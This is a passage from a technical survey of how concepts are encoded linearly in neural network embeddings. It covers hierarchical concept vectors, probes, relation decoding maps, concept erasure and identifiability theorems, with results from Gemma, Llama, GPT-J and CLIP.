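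The angles also seem to depend on which vectors one measures. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applies the same estimator to the internal activations of two models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B, using texts about 32 mathematical structures. For 120 pairs of a structure and one of its ancestors in the hierarchy, the cosine that should be 0 was about −0.67, compared with −0.70 for unrelated structures. If the parent and child vectors are equally long, a cosine of −0.67 means that the cosine between them is only about 0.1. This small test used whole texts instead of single words, so it doesn't contradict the results for Gemma's output vectors, but it suggests that they may not extend to other layers or kinds of concept.

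### Geometry from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a simpler explanation for the hierarchical structure. They found that the tendency of two words to appear near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between them. They then worked out what embeddings should result from a method such as word2vec, which learns from these co-occurrences.

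In a small example hierarchy, organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. The theory predicts that the first principal component varies only with a word's level in the hierarchy, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart found this order, from broad divisions to fine ones, in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma's unembedding vectors.

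Their theory also implies that the animal equation approximately holds. On the second component, "bird" and "fish" have the same score by symmetry. With the decay rate they fitted to this tree, "animal" scores about 15% higher, and the plant words have the corresponding negative scores. Word statistics alone can therefore make the scores nearly equal, without any mechanism in the model specifically for hierarchies. Perfect steering would require exact equality, but approximate equality doesn't show that the model was under any pressure to steer perfectly.

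### Hierarchies in the middle layers

The theorems apply only to the final layer and to categories of single tokens. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied earlier layers and longer names, such as "Babe Ruth", in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

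For each domain and level of the hierarchy, the researchers used a linear map plus a constant to approximate how the model gets from the hidden activation for a child, such as "Tokyo", to the later activation for its parent, "Japan". They used a low-rank approximate inverse of the map to carry each parent's activation back to the earlier layer, giving one vector per parent. They predicted that a child belonged to the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the child's activation. To test whether the maps generalised, they fitted them to some branches of each hierarchy, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa.

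They also tried to change the model's answer by subtracting the vector for the true parent and adding the vector for another parent. They counted this as a success if the new parent became more likely than the true one. The table gives the range of results across the five domains.

| Model | Correct parent predicted | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69–96% | 14–75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53–96% | 12–65% |
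| Qwen3 8B | 62–98% | 19–55% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58–90% | 12–55% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the method predicted the correct parent 75% of the time on average, compared with 55% for a linear classifier trained on the children's activations. Steering succeeded 56% of the time, but only 0.14% of the time with random vectors of the same length. The tests used only facts the models had already identified correctly in a multiple-choice quiz, so missing knowledge alone does not explain the failures. For research topics, and for Qwen3 14B in several domains, the vectors identified the parent fairly well, but steering with them had little success.

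Performance peaked when the inverse map had a rank of about 150–250, in models with 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. The map therefore uses a small part of the space, but all the parents at one level of a domain share it, and each parent has only one vector, so the rank is not the number of equations that "Japan" satisfies. The predictions depend only on which dot product is largest. A city in Japan has to score higher on the "Japan" vector than on the others, but Japanese cities can have very different scores on that vector. The results are good evidence that models encode hierarchies linearly, but they don't test whether the members of a category satisfy an equation.

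The relevant subspaces also differed between domains. A map fitted to one domain often predicted parents fairly well in another, but steering worked much less well and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. The vectors were still arranged similarly, clustering by branch and then varying with depth. The measured difference in shape was 0.3–2.5 between two hierarchies and about 4.3 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text.

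Sakata and colleagues also checked whether changing a child's direct parent affected the model's answers about higher levels. If the categories were nested, moving Paris from France to Japan should also move it from Europe to Asia, while moving it to Germany should leave it in Europe. These edits sometimes produced both results, but the frequency varied between domains and models.

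## Linear probes and relation maps as sources of equations

The equations for word categories apply only to a model's final layer. Researchers can fit a linear probe at any layer for any property they can label, so probes are the easiest source of candidate rows for the constraint matrix A. But only some kinds of probe give an equation that the instances of a concept should satisfy.

### What each kind of probe yields

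A regression probe predicts a number, such as a city's latitude. If the prediction is w · x + t, the points with a predicted latitude of 48 form the hyperplane w · x = 48 − t, and other latitudes give parallel hyperplanes. A second probe for longitude adds a second row to A, so each place on the map corresponds to an affine subspace defined by a rank-2 system. Regression suits Ax = b because training penalises predictions that are either above or below the required value.

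A two-class logistic regression probe gives a film review the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(w · x + t))) of being positive. This probability is one half on the hyperplane w · x + t = 0, and positive reviews lie in the half-space on one side of it. A probability of 90% corresponds to a score w · x + t of about 2.2 and 99% to about 4.6, while certainty would need an infinite score. Training also does little to give positive reviews similar scores, since 5 and 50 are both on the right side. A probe can therefore be perfectly accurate even if the concept's instances satisfy no common equation of the form w · x = c.

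With K classes, a softmax probe gives class k a probability proportional to exp(wₖ · x + tₖ). Comparing each class with the last one gives

ln(pₖ/p_K) = (wₖ − w_K) · x + tₖ − t_K.

Fixing all the probabilities fixes K − 1 linear quantities, so the points that share those probabilities form an affine subspace of codimension at most K − 1.

For example, suppose a probe for the tense of a sentence has three-dimensional inputs and these scores:

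past: 2x₁ + x₃

present: x₂ + x₃

future: x₃

If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then 2x₁ = ln 6 ≈ 1.79 and x₂ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The solution set is the line (0.90, 1.10, q), where q is any real number. Changing x₃ shifts all three scores equally, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The three weight vectors are linearly independent, but the probabilities depend only on their two independent differences, so the span of all three vectors has one more dimension than the readout space.

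The codimension can also be lower than K − 1. If the scores for "cold", "mild" and "hot" are −x₁, 0 and x₁, a single equation fixes all three probabilities.

The points where "past" is the most likely answer form a wedge, defined by 2x₁ > x₂ and x₁ > 0. So a softmax probe gives inequalities for a class, and equations for the points that share a particular set of probabilities.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used such probes to predict a language model's own answers. They asked the model for the tense of a sentence and recorded the probabilities of "past", "present" and "future". They trained a softmax probe to reproduce these probabilities from the embedding of the sentence alone. If the probe were perfect, all sentences with the same probabilities would lie in an affine subspace of codimension at most 2.

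The average mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 for identical probabilities), was about 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.23 for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. In a test with 20 languages, the probe's top answer matched Llama's with an F1 score of 0.98, but the score for Gemma was only 0.62. At most 19 independent rows were therefore enough to recover nearly all of Llama's answers from embeddings with 4,096 entries.

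These probes predict the model's own answer, which may be wrong. When asked whether a sentence expressed an opinion or a fact, Llama had an F1 score of 0.63 against human labels, slightly below the 0.64 for always guessing the most common label. The probe still matched Llama's answers with a score of 0.88. Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, and a probe can reproduce constant probabilities with all its weights at zero. The equations then have rank 0, so a good match gives no information about the embeddings.

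### Rank-limited probes

In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) made an early attempt to count the rows a property needs. They took word embeddings from BERT and ELMo, an older language model, projected them onto r dimensions, and trained a small neural network to predict a grammatical label from the result. They then looked for the smallest r that brought accuracy within five percentage points of the best they could get. As a control, they repeated the search with arbitrary labels.

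| Task | Dimensions in BERT (of 768) | Dimensions in ELMo (of 1,024) | Arbitrary labels, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 4–10 | 5–6 | 26–256 |
| Type of grammatical link between two words (45 labels) | 5–6 | 3–5 | 24–512 |
| Which word depends on which | 13–20 | 11–21 | 7–23 |

The ranges cover the different layers. The first two tasks needed far fewer dimensions than their controls, so the result isn't just a property of the embeddings. The third task showed no gap, and Hernandez and Andreas suspect that its control, which had only three labels, was too easy.

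"Rank" here means the number of readout dimensions that are enough to tell the labels apart, not the number of equations that, for example, all plural nouns satisfy. Two dimensions could be enough for 45 tags if the tags formed 45 clusters around a circle, because a softmax probe could have one weight vector pointing at each cluster. Plural nouns might also share many quantities that a classifier doesn't need. The network after the projection was also non-linear, although linear classifiers did only slightly worse.

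Hernandez and Andreas also found nested subspaces. Inside a subspace for all parts of speech, they searched for a smaller one that could distinguish the kinds of noun, and inside that for one that could distinguish singular from plural proper nouns. They did the same for verbs. Many layers had nested subspaces, and the noun and verb subspaces needed about half as many dimensions as the one for all tags. But in three of the five BERT layers, they found no smaller subspace for nouns.

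This nesting does not contradict the theorem that a narrower concept has a larger readout space. The theorem is about belonging to a category, while the task here was to say which kind of noun a word is. That requires fewer distinctions than naming any part of speech, so it can need fewer rows.

### From subjects to objects

A relation map, like the one Sakata and colleagues used to get from "Tokyo" to "Japan", predicts a whole vector instead of a label. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the", which a model should complete with "trumpet". Let s be the hidden activation for the subject, Miles Davis, at an intermediate layer, and o the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". They approximated the computation between the two by

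o ≈ Ws + c.

They called this a linear relational embedding, a term from earlier work by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton. To find W, they calculated how o changes when each entry of s changes slightly, and averaged the resulting matrices of derivatives over eight examples. The constant c is the average difference between o and Ws. They also multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for the 2021 language model GPT-J, because the derivatives underestimated how much o changes.

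Now take the relation "is located in the country of" and fix o at the vector for France. The subjects then satisfy

Ws = o_France − c,

which has the form Ax = b. The relation supplies the constraint matrix and the object supplies the valuation, so cities in Japan lie in a parallel set.

However, W is a square matrix with thousands of rows, and if it is invertible, the equation has exactly one solution, so every French city would need the same embedding. In practice W has a few large singular values and many small ones. Suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.01), c is zero and o_France is (4, 0). The only exact solution is (2, 0). But W sends Paris at (2, 3) to (4, 0.03) and Lyon at (2, −5) to (4, −0.05), and both are probably close enough to (4, 0) for the model to answer "France". Ignoring the second row leaves 2s₁ = 4, a line that contains both cities. The rank of "located in France"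 therefore depends on which singular values we treat as zero.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations on GPT-J, using only facts that it recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first word as the full model for most subjects. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method matched the model's output more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies. Keeping only the constant (o ≈ s + c) worked much less well, so a single displacement doesn't describe most relations. For word forms, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that the map works nearly as well without the constant.

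As in the hierarchy tests, high agreement doesn't show that French cities satisfy a common equation, because "France" is the top prediction throughout a region of the output space.

### Inverting the map

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, ran the map backwards to get a vector for each concept, such as "located in France". An ordinary inverse would amplify noise. In the example above, it divides by 0.01, so an error of 0.05 in the second entry of o moves s by 5. They therefore used a low-rank pseudo-inverse W†, which inverts the large singular values and drops the others. The concept's vector is the average of

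W†(o − c)

over examples with that object, scaled to length 1. In the two-dimensional example, this formula gives (2, 0) before scaling, the point on the line closest to the origin. The vector is thus an offset of the solution set, not one of its equations.

They used these vectors to classify cities and edit the model's answers in much the same way as Sakata and colleagues later did for hierarchies, applying each edit at every layer. They compared the vectors with a support vector machine (a linear classifier that maximizes the gap between classes) and with the average activation of each object's subjects.

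| Method | Accuracy, Llama 2 7B | Successful edits, Llama 2 7B | Accuracy, GPT-J | Successful edits, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted relation map | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Support vector machine | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average activation | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The advantage over the support vector machine was statistically significant except for accuracy on GPT-J, where the support vector machine did better in two of the five random splits. The tests left out relations in which each object has only one subject, such as capitals, because these relations leave no unseen subjects to test.

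For Llama 2, performance peaked with an inverse of rank about 200, out of a possible 4,096, and was much worse with the full inverse. As in the hierarchy tests, all the relation's objects share these 200 or so directions, so the rank is only a rough upper limit on the number of equations needed to distinguish "located in France" from "located in" another country.

Accuracy also depended on the choice of examples. When Chanin and colleagues estimated the map from a single example, accuracy was 69% if the example's object differed from the concept's and 31% if it was the same. They had no explanation for this. One possible explanation is algebraic. With one example, c = o − Ws, so if o comes from that same example, W†(o − c) = W†Ws, which is the example's activation projected onto the directions that W† keeps. A vector for "located in France" estimated from Paris would then contain whatever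 other information about Paris lies along those directions.

### What makes a relation linear

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) studied why some relations have good maps and others don't. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, they fitted maps for 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. The maps' predictions matched the model's 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father.

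They could predict these differences without using the relation. They put each subject into the prompt "{} is known for" and used the model's derivatives to see which words the subject's activation made more likely. The higher the model's answer for a relation ranked among these words, the better the relation's map tended to work. The correlation across relations was 0.74, compared with 0.46 for how often subject and object appeared in the same training documents. This suggests that a relation is linear when its answer is already prominent in the subject's embedding. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its simplified model, the subject's embedding contains the answer to each relation as a linearly decodable component.

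Another experiment by Rohweder and colleagues is relevant to interpreting W. They added the constant c from the map for capitals to the term Ws from the map for largest cities, and applied the result to 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. This gave the correct capital for 12 of them, as many as the original map for capitals. The constant alone gave none. Swapping the terms between "plays the sport" and "plays the position" also made little difference.

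In these cases the two relations have nearly interchangeable matrices, and the constant determines the relation. In the form Ax = b, "has Canberra as its capital" and "has Sydney as its largest city" would have the same A and b, because Ws is the same vector for Australia in both. That is reasonable for two descriptions of one country, but it means that the rows of W don't measure "capital" as a separate quantity the way a redness row measures redness. The experiment covered only two pairs of closely related relations, so more distant ones may have less in common.

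Some high scores are also due more to the test than to what the model represents. The maps predict only the first token of an answer, and for people's universities the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can get these right without representing which university a person attended. A name's gender has only two likely answers, so the map can do well even if gender isn't prominent in the embedding. Rohweder and colleagues also chose each map's layer and scaling constant using the same subjects they scored it on, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high.

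### Measurement and intervention

A good probe shows that a property is readable, but the model may not use that property. Hernandez and Andreas cite a study in which probes detected certain grammatical features in models trained on tasks for which those features were irrelevant.

Hernandez and colleagues found that GPT-J can follow a false statement repeated in its prompt even when the true fact can be read from its activations. They gave the model prompts that stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asked for the capital again. On 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time. When they applied the relation map to the activation for "England", the true answer came first 54% of the time.

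Even when a model uses a property, steering with the vector used to read it can change other properties too, as the redness example showed. In their paper on the linear representation hypothesis, Park and colleagues derive how reading and steering vectors are related in a model's final layer. The dot product of a reading vector r for gender with the context embedding gives the log odds of "queen" against "king", up to a scaling factor. A steering vector v for gender must have a positive dot product with r and a dot product of zero with the reading vector of every concept that can vary independently of gender.

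Suppose the reading vectors are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. Adding (1, 0) to a context changes both readings by 1. Adding (1, −1) also changes the gender reading by 1 and leaves the language reading unchanged, because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. The gender reading vector therefore gives the equation for a fixed gender, but a vector that steers gender alone must keep the context within the solution set for a fixed language.

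Park and colleagues show that, under their assumptions about the vocabulary, v = Cov(γ)⁻¹r, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. In the example, if the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the formula turns r = (1, 0) into v = (1, −1). They tested the formula on Llama 2 with prompts such as "Long live the". As they added more of the gender vector, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, while the odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed.

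Their reading vectors came from pairs of words that differ only in the concept. A trained probe can also go wrong because it learns from any correlation in its data. If most of the French texts were about men, a probe for French could give weight to maleness. Its predictions would be accurate on similar texts, but its level sets would be the wrong hyperplanes for French.

Removing a subspace gives more direct evidence that a model uses it. Hernandez and Andreas removed three dimensions that distinguish verb forms from BERT's last layer. BERT then became worse at choosing between forms such as "is" and "are", but not at choosing a noun that agreed with the verb. Removing four dimensions for nouns had the opposite effect. The total probability of a verb in the verb's position fell only from 54% to 50%, so BERT still put nouns and verbs in the right places. The test used a small set of similar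 sentences, but it shows that a few rows can affect the output.

### All of a concept and nothing else

If a set of rows captures a concept completely, the readout space should contain all the information about the concept and nothing else. Two frameworks divide this requirement into similar parts.

| Requirement | *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* | Naowarat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The subspace has the concept's information | Encapsulation | Retention |
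| The rest of the space doesn't | Erasure | Leakage |
| The subspace has no other information | Containment | Purity |
| Other information survives its removal | Stability | Interference |

Naowarat and colleagues also use "containment", but for retention and leakage together.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* measures information by the model's next-word probabilities instead of training a new classifier. It also addresses a problem caused by correlations. Suppose that in some texts "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The next verb then reveals the number, even if number has its own direction. Removing all information about number would therefore require removing the identity of the verb as well. To avoid this, the paper combines the part of an embedding inside the subspace with the outside part of a different, independently chosen embedding, which breaks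 the correlation between the two parts.

The test was applied to one-dimensional subspaces found by LEACE, the concept-erasure method. A score of 1 is ideal. For singular and plural verbs in GPT-2 Large, erasure was 0.78, encapsulation 0.52, containment 0.87 and stability 1.00. Scores for Llama 2 were similar. Across all the concepts tested, including opinions about food and service in restaurant reviews, the averages were 0.64, 0.50, 0.77 and 0.83. A single direction thus held about half of the information about a typical concept, along with some information about other things.

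This was still enough to control whether the models preferred singular or plural verbs. The researchers replaced the part of the embedding inside the subspace with the corresponding part from a singular or plural context. Both models then preferred the chosen verb form almost as often as they had preferred the correct one before the intervention. The same intervention failed for grammatical gender in a small French model, where encapsulation was only 0.34.

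Naowarat and colleagues use classifiers, so their scores are percentages. The table compares two ways of finding the subspace. For reference, it also gives the accuracy from the whole embedding and from guessing the most common label. The first two concepts come from BERT's embeddings of biographies, and the other two from HuBERT, a speech model.

| Concept | Logistic regression: inside / outside | LEACE: inside / outside | Whole embedding | Guessing |
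|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.3 / 98.7 | 99.3 / 58.6 | 99.1 | 53.5 |
| Profession (28) | 77.7 / 63.8 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 74.7 | 30.0 |
| Speech sound (39) | 87.0 / 85.6 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 87.8 | 7.8 |
| Speaker (40) | 47.3 / 63.0 | 48.9 / 54.4 | 79.9 | 2.7 |

Like gender, the other three concepts are encoded redundantly, since a lot of information about them remains outside the subspace from logistic regression. LEACE left much less behind, but on new data it still missed some information about speech sounds and a lot about speakers.

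The subspaces also overlapped. A classifier could predict gender 73% of the time from LEACE's subspace for profession, and removing that subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Removing the gender subspace raised the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. The gender subspace is one-dimensional and can't hold much information about 28 professions, so this second test alone would have missed the overlap.

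Speaker identity was difficult to capture in a subspace because the test speakers were not the ones used to find it. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a 40-dimensional subspace from 1,172 speakers instead of 40, and speaker-identification accuracy was 60.9% inside it and 39.7% outside. With 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, accuracy was 77.4% inside and 6.9% outside. But a classifier could then identify speech sounds from the speaker subspace about 70% of the time, up from 11% with 40 dimensions. So a constraint matrix with enough rows to identify unfamiliar speakers also captures much of what they are saying.

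## When data are enough to determine the equations

Probes and relation maps take a network's embeddings as given. Another network might fit the same data with different embeddings, and the equations for "dark red" might then pick out different images. A concept's equations are identifiable if every model that fits the data gives the same equations, apart from harmless differences such as units.

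Unlabelled data are not enough to determine the equations. Suppose every image comes from two independent, normally distributed numbers, z₁ and z₂, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that z₁ is redness. The numbers (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. A second model could use either of them in place of z₁ and still produce the same images with the same probabilities, so no number of unlabelled images can show which model's first number is redness.

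### What the theorem recovers

Rajendran and colleagues prove that filtered datasets can settle the matter. Their theorem concerns n atomic concepts, such as redness and size, with vectors a₁, …, aₙ. The data are one unfiltered collection of images and n + 1 filtered ones, each containing images that people judged to have certain values of one or more concepts. If the filters are varied enough, any two models that fit all n + 2 datasets agree on the concepts up to scaling, shift and order. In symbols, once the concepts are matched up,

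ãᵢ · f̃⁻¹(X) = λᵢ(aᵢ · f⁻¹(X) + cᵢ),

where the tildes mark the second model and λᵢ is not zero.

The two models' values for redness are related like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, except that λᵢ can be negative, so that one value rises as the other falls. Images with the same redness value in one model also have the same value in the other, so the corresponding hyperplanes contain the same images. The theorem does not recover the angles between concepts, or anything about the directions that no filter uses.

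The number of datasets needed doesn't depend on the dimension of the embedding space. For five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions, seven datasets are enough. Methods that recover all 1,000 underlying factors need about 1,000 datasets from interventions, but they also recover much more, which explains part of the difference.

Seven datasets could still require a great many images, because the theorem assumes that we know each dataset's distribution exactly. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) deals with finite data at a later step, after a causal method has learned a representation. It uses only a few labels to match that representation to human concepts. It presents a linear estimator with guarantees for finite samples, and a more flexible one whose guarantee holds only as the amount of data goes to infinity.

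### How varied the filters must be

As before, f is differentiable and one-to-one, and the concept vectors are linearly independent. The theorem also assumes that the errors in people's judgements are Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ, and that every concept appears in at least one filter.

The diversity conditions use two matrices with a row for each filtered dataset and a column for each concept. The entry of M is 1/σ² if the dataset is filtered on that concept and 0 if it isn't. The entry of B is the required value divided by σ², or again 0. Take σ = 1 and two concepts, redness and size:

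| Filtered dataset | Row of M | Row of B |
|---|---|---|
| Dark red (redness 8) | (1, 0) | (8, 0) |
| Small (size 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Pale and large (redness 3, size 9) | (1, 1) | (3, 9) |

One condition is that M has rank n and some vector v satisfies vᵀM = 0 while every entry of vᵀB is non-zero. Here v = (1, 1, −1) works, since vᵀM = (0, 0) and vᵀB = (5, −7). If the last dataset contained small dark red objects instead, its row of B would be (8, 2), vᵀB would be (0, 0), and the theorem wouldn't apply. So the required values must change between datasets.

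Under this condition, if every filter used only one concept, each concept would need two datasets with different values. Five concepts would then need 11 datasets, including the unfiltered one. Using only seven requires filters that combine concepts.

The other condition is that for every pair of concepts i and j, some dataset is filtered on i but not on j. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of a person who sees only red objects that are large and large objects that are red, and so cannot tell the two concepts apart. If every dataset is filtered on both concepts, the weight of an image depends on sums such as (redness − 8)² + (size − 9)², the squared distance from a point in the plane of redness and size. Rotating that plane leaves distances unchanged, so a model with the concepts (redness + size)/√2 and (redness − size)/√2 would fit equally well.

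Correlations in the base collection are less of a problem. Most of its dark red things can be cherries, as long as some aren't. But the proof treats every point of the embedding space as a possible input, which is a strong assumption for real images.

### Why the log-odds are enough

The proof starts from the log-odds that an image comes from a filtered dataset and not from an equally large sample of the base collection. A filtered dataset's density is the base density p(Z) times the filter's weight, so p(Z) cancels, however complicated it is:

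ln p_C(Z) − ln p(Z) = −Σᵢ (aᵢ · Z − bᵢ)²/2σ² + constant,

where the sum runs over the concepts in the filter. The log-odds are therefore quadratic in the concept values. Converting densities of Z into densities of X multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels too. We can thus estimate the log-odds for any image by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, without knowing f.

Suppose the only concept is redness, r, and one dataset is filtered at r = 8 and another at r = 3. The log-odds are −(r − 8)²/2 plus a constant for the first dataset and −(r − 3)²/2 plus a constant for the second. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the r² terms and leaves 5r plus a constant, which is redness up to scaling and shift.

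With the three filtered datasets in the table, adding the first two log-odds and subtracting the third gives 5r − 7s plus a constant, where s is size. Suppose a second model with the same M and B assigns an image the values r̃ and s̃. The dark red dataset determines (r − 8)², so r̃ is either r or 16 − r. Similarly, the small dataset implies that s̃ is either s or 4 − s. Since 5r̃ − 7s̃ must also equal 5r − 7s, the model can have r̃ = 16 − r and s̃ = s only where r = 8, r̃ = r and s̃ = 4 − s only where s = 2, and r̃ = 16 − r and s̃ = 4 − s only on the line 5r − 7s = 26. Everywhere else r̃ = r and s̃ = s, and by continuity this also holds at the exceptions. The same conclusion follows in general from differentiating the log-odds and solving linear equations.

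Rajendran and colleagues count dimensions to show that the second model must also have the same M and B, up to the order and units of the concepts. The images with the highest log-odds for the dark red dataset all have redness 8, so they form a set of codimension 1. For the pale and large dataset, the codimension is 2. The sum of the two log-odds is highest at redness 5.5 and size 9, which has codimension 2 rather than 3, so the filters must share a concept. This uses the formula for the rank of a conjunction in reverse. A researcher therefore doesn't need to know in advance how many concepts there are or which filters used them.

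An easier proof, adapted from earlier work by Khemakhem and colleagues, requires 2n + 1 datasets. With that many, linear algebra shows that a concept value in one model and its square are both polynomials of degree at most 2 in the other model's Z. If the value had degree 2, its square would have degree 4, so the value must be linear. Rajendran and colleagues expect that n + 1 datasets might be enough under suitable conditions, but they haven't proved it.

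### Tests on synthetic data

To test the theorem, Rajendran and colleagues generated points Z from a mixture of three Gaussians, passed them through a random linear map or a small random neural network, and made n + 1 filtered datasets of 5,000 samples each. They then trained a network to distinguish each filtered dataset from the base data. The network's last layer could combine only n outputs and their squares, as in the formula for the log-odds, so those outputs should become the concept values.

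The table compares the outputs with the true values, averaged over five runs. R² is the share of the variation explained, and the correlation is computed between each concept and its matching output, then averaged over the concepts.

| Concepts | Dimensions of Z | Linear map: R² / correlation | Neural network: R² / correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.99 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.92 |
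| 4 | 8 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.87 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.84 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.94 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.84 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.72 |

Recovery was good in small spaces, with R² of 0.94–0.99 and correlations of 0.86–0.98 in the first three rows. It was clearly worse in 25 dimensions, even though the theorem requires the same number of datasets there. A larger space can make the concepts harder to find if the number of samples and the training method stay the same. A language model's embedding space has more than a hundred times as many dimensions as the largest space tested here.

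### Shapes in CLIP

Rajendran and colleagues ran a test on real networks using CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Captions act somewhat like filters, since the images captioned "a red flower" are a dataset filtered on two concepts. The researchers used images from 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-drawn rooms that each contain one object. They tested two versions of CLIP, one built on a vision transformer and the other on an older design called a residual network.

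For each property, "Concepts as affine subspaces" trains a logistic regression probe on every pair of values, such as cube and ball, and averages the probes' directions into one vector a. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of a · Z for the shapes in held-out images.

| Version of CLIP | Ellipsoid | Ball | Cylinder | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | −11.8 ± 3.1 | −3.6 ± 1.6 | 2.9 ± 1.6 | 8.2 ± 1.4 |
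| Residual network | −5.5 ± 1.7 | −1.2 ± 0.7 | 2.9 ± 0.9 | 6.9 ± 0.9 |

The embeddings of each shape cluster around a separate hyperplane, and the hyperplanes are parallel. Logistic regression does little to give all cubes the same score, so the method alone doesn't explain the clustering. These clusters are also thinner, relative to the gaps between them, than the slab of animal words in Gemma. However, the training and test images showed the same few objects in the same kind of room, and photographs of cubes might vary much more.

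Other properties fitted less well. The eight object sizes came out in the right order, but neighbouring sizes overlapped. The vector for scene orientation measured roughly how far the view was turned, but not whether it was turned left or right. Hues on opposite sides of the colour wheel could get almost the same value, which Rajendran and colleagues attribute to colour needing at least two numbers. An equation in one of these vectors would therefore not pick out a single orientation or hue.

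The theorem predicts that two models' values for a concept are linearly related, so their correlation should be 1 or −1. The measured correlation was 0.95 for shape, 0.83–0.86 for the three hues, −0.70 for orientation and 0.53 for size. The figure for size is puzzling because both models' average values fell steadily as the object grew. If all sizes are equally common, those averages and their spreads imply a correlation of at least about 0.8.

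Rajendran and colleagues caution that these results do not explain CLIP's behaviour, because its training objective doesn't directly match their theory. The same caution applies more strongly to language models, which learn from text that nobody has filtered by concept. The theorem also assumes that the concepts are linear in Z, so it shows when two models with linear concepts must agree, but not why a network's concepts would be linear.

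### Recognising new combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) offer a possible reason in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. Compositional generalisation is the ability to recognise familiar things in new combinations, such as a person on top of a cat after seeing only cats on top of people. They ask what properties embeddings must have for linear probes trained on some combinations to work on all of them.

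The result depends on three requirements. The embedding space must have room for every combination of concept values, probes trained on any permitted selection of combinations must classify all the others correctly, and retraining on a different permitted selection must not change the probabilities for any input. For six yes-or-no concepts, which have 64 combinations, a permitted selection can be any 33 of them. The result also holds if each permitted selection is instead one combination plus the six that differ from it in a single concept.

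If gradient descent trains the probes with the usual cross-entropy loss, these requirements imply that each embedding is a sum of one vector per concept:

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k,

where uᵢ depends only on the value of concept i. The displacement that changes one concept must also be perpendicular to the displacement for any other.

Suppose a red square has the embedding (0, 0), a blue square (4, 0) and a red circle (0, 3). The blue circle must then be at (4, 3). All red things satisfy x₁ = 0 and all blue things x₁ = 4, so each colour has its own linear equation. If the blue circle were at (5, 3), a colour probe trained on the other three points would have a vertical boundary, but one trained without the red square would have a boundary tilted about 18 degrees from vertical and give different probabilities.

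The proof relies on gradient descent's tendency to find the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. For the probabilities to stay the same after retraining, every example must be as far from the boundary as the nearest ones. The examples of each class therefore lie on a hyperplane rather than anywhere in a half-space.

The right angles are consistent with Rajendran and colleagues' point that data cannot determine angles between concepts, because gradient descent also depends on distances in the coordinates it works in. Shearing the embedding space would keep every concept's equation intact but change which boundary the probe learns.

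Uselis and colleagues tested trained vision models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They whitened the embeddings after restricting them to the directions that the probes used. A sum of one vector per concept explained 40–60% of the variation, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Displacements for different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models with more additive embeddings were better at recognising unseen combinations of concepts.

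"Requires" in the title therefore applies to an ideal that current models only partly meet. Exact stability under retraining is a strict condition, and a model could recognise most new combinations without meeting it. The theory also covers only the retraining of probes on fixed embeddings, so it doesn't show that training a whole network leads to this geometry. The correlation with accuracy is encouraging, but it may arise simply because better models do better on both measures.

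### Recovering only the readout space

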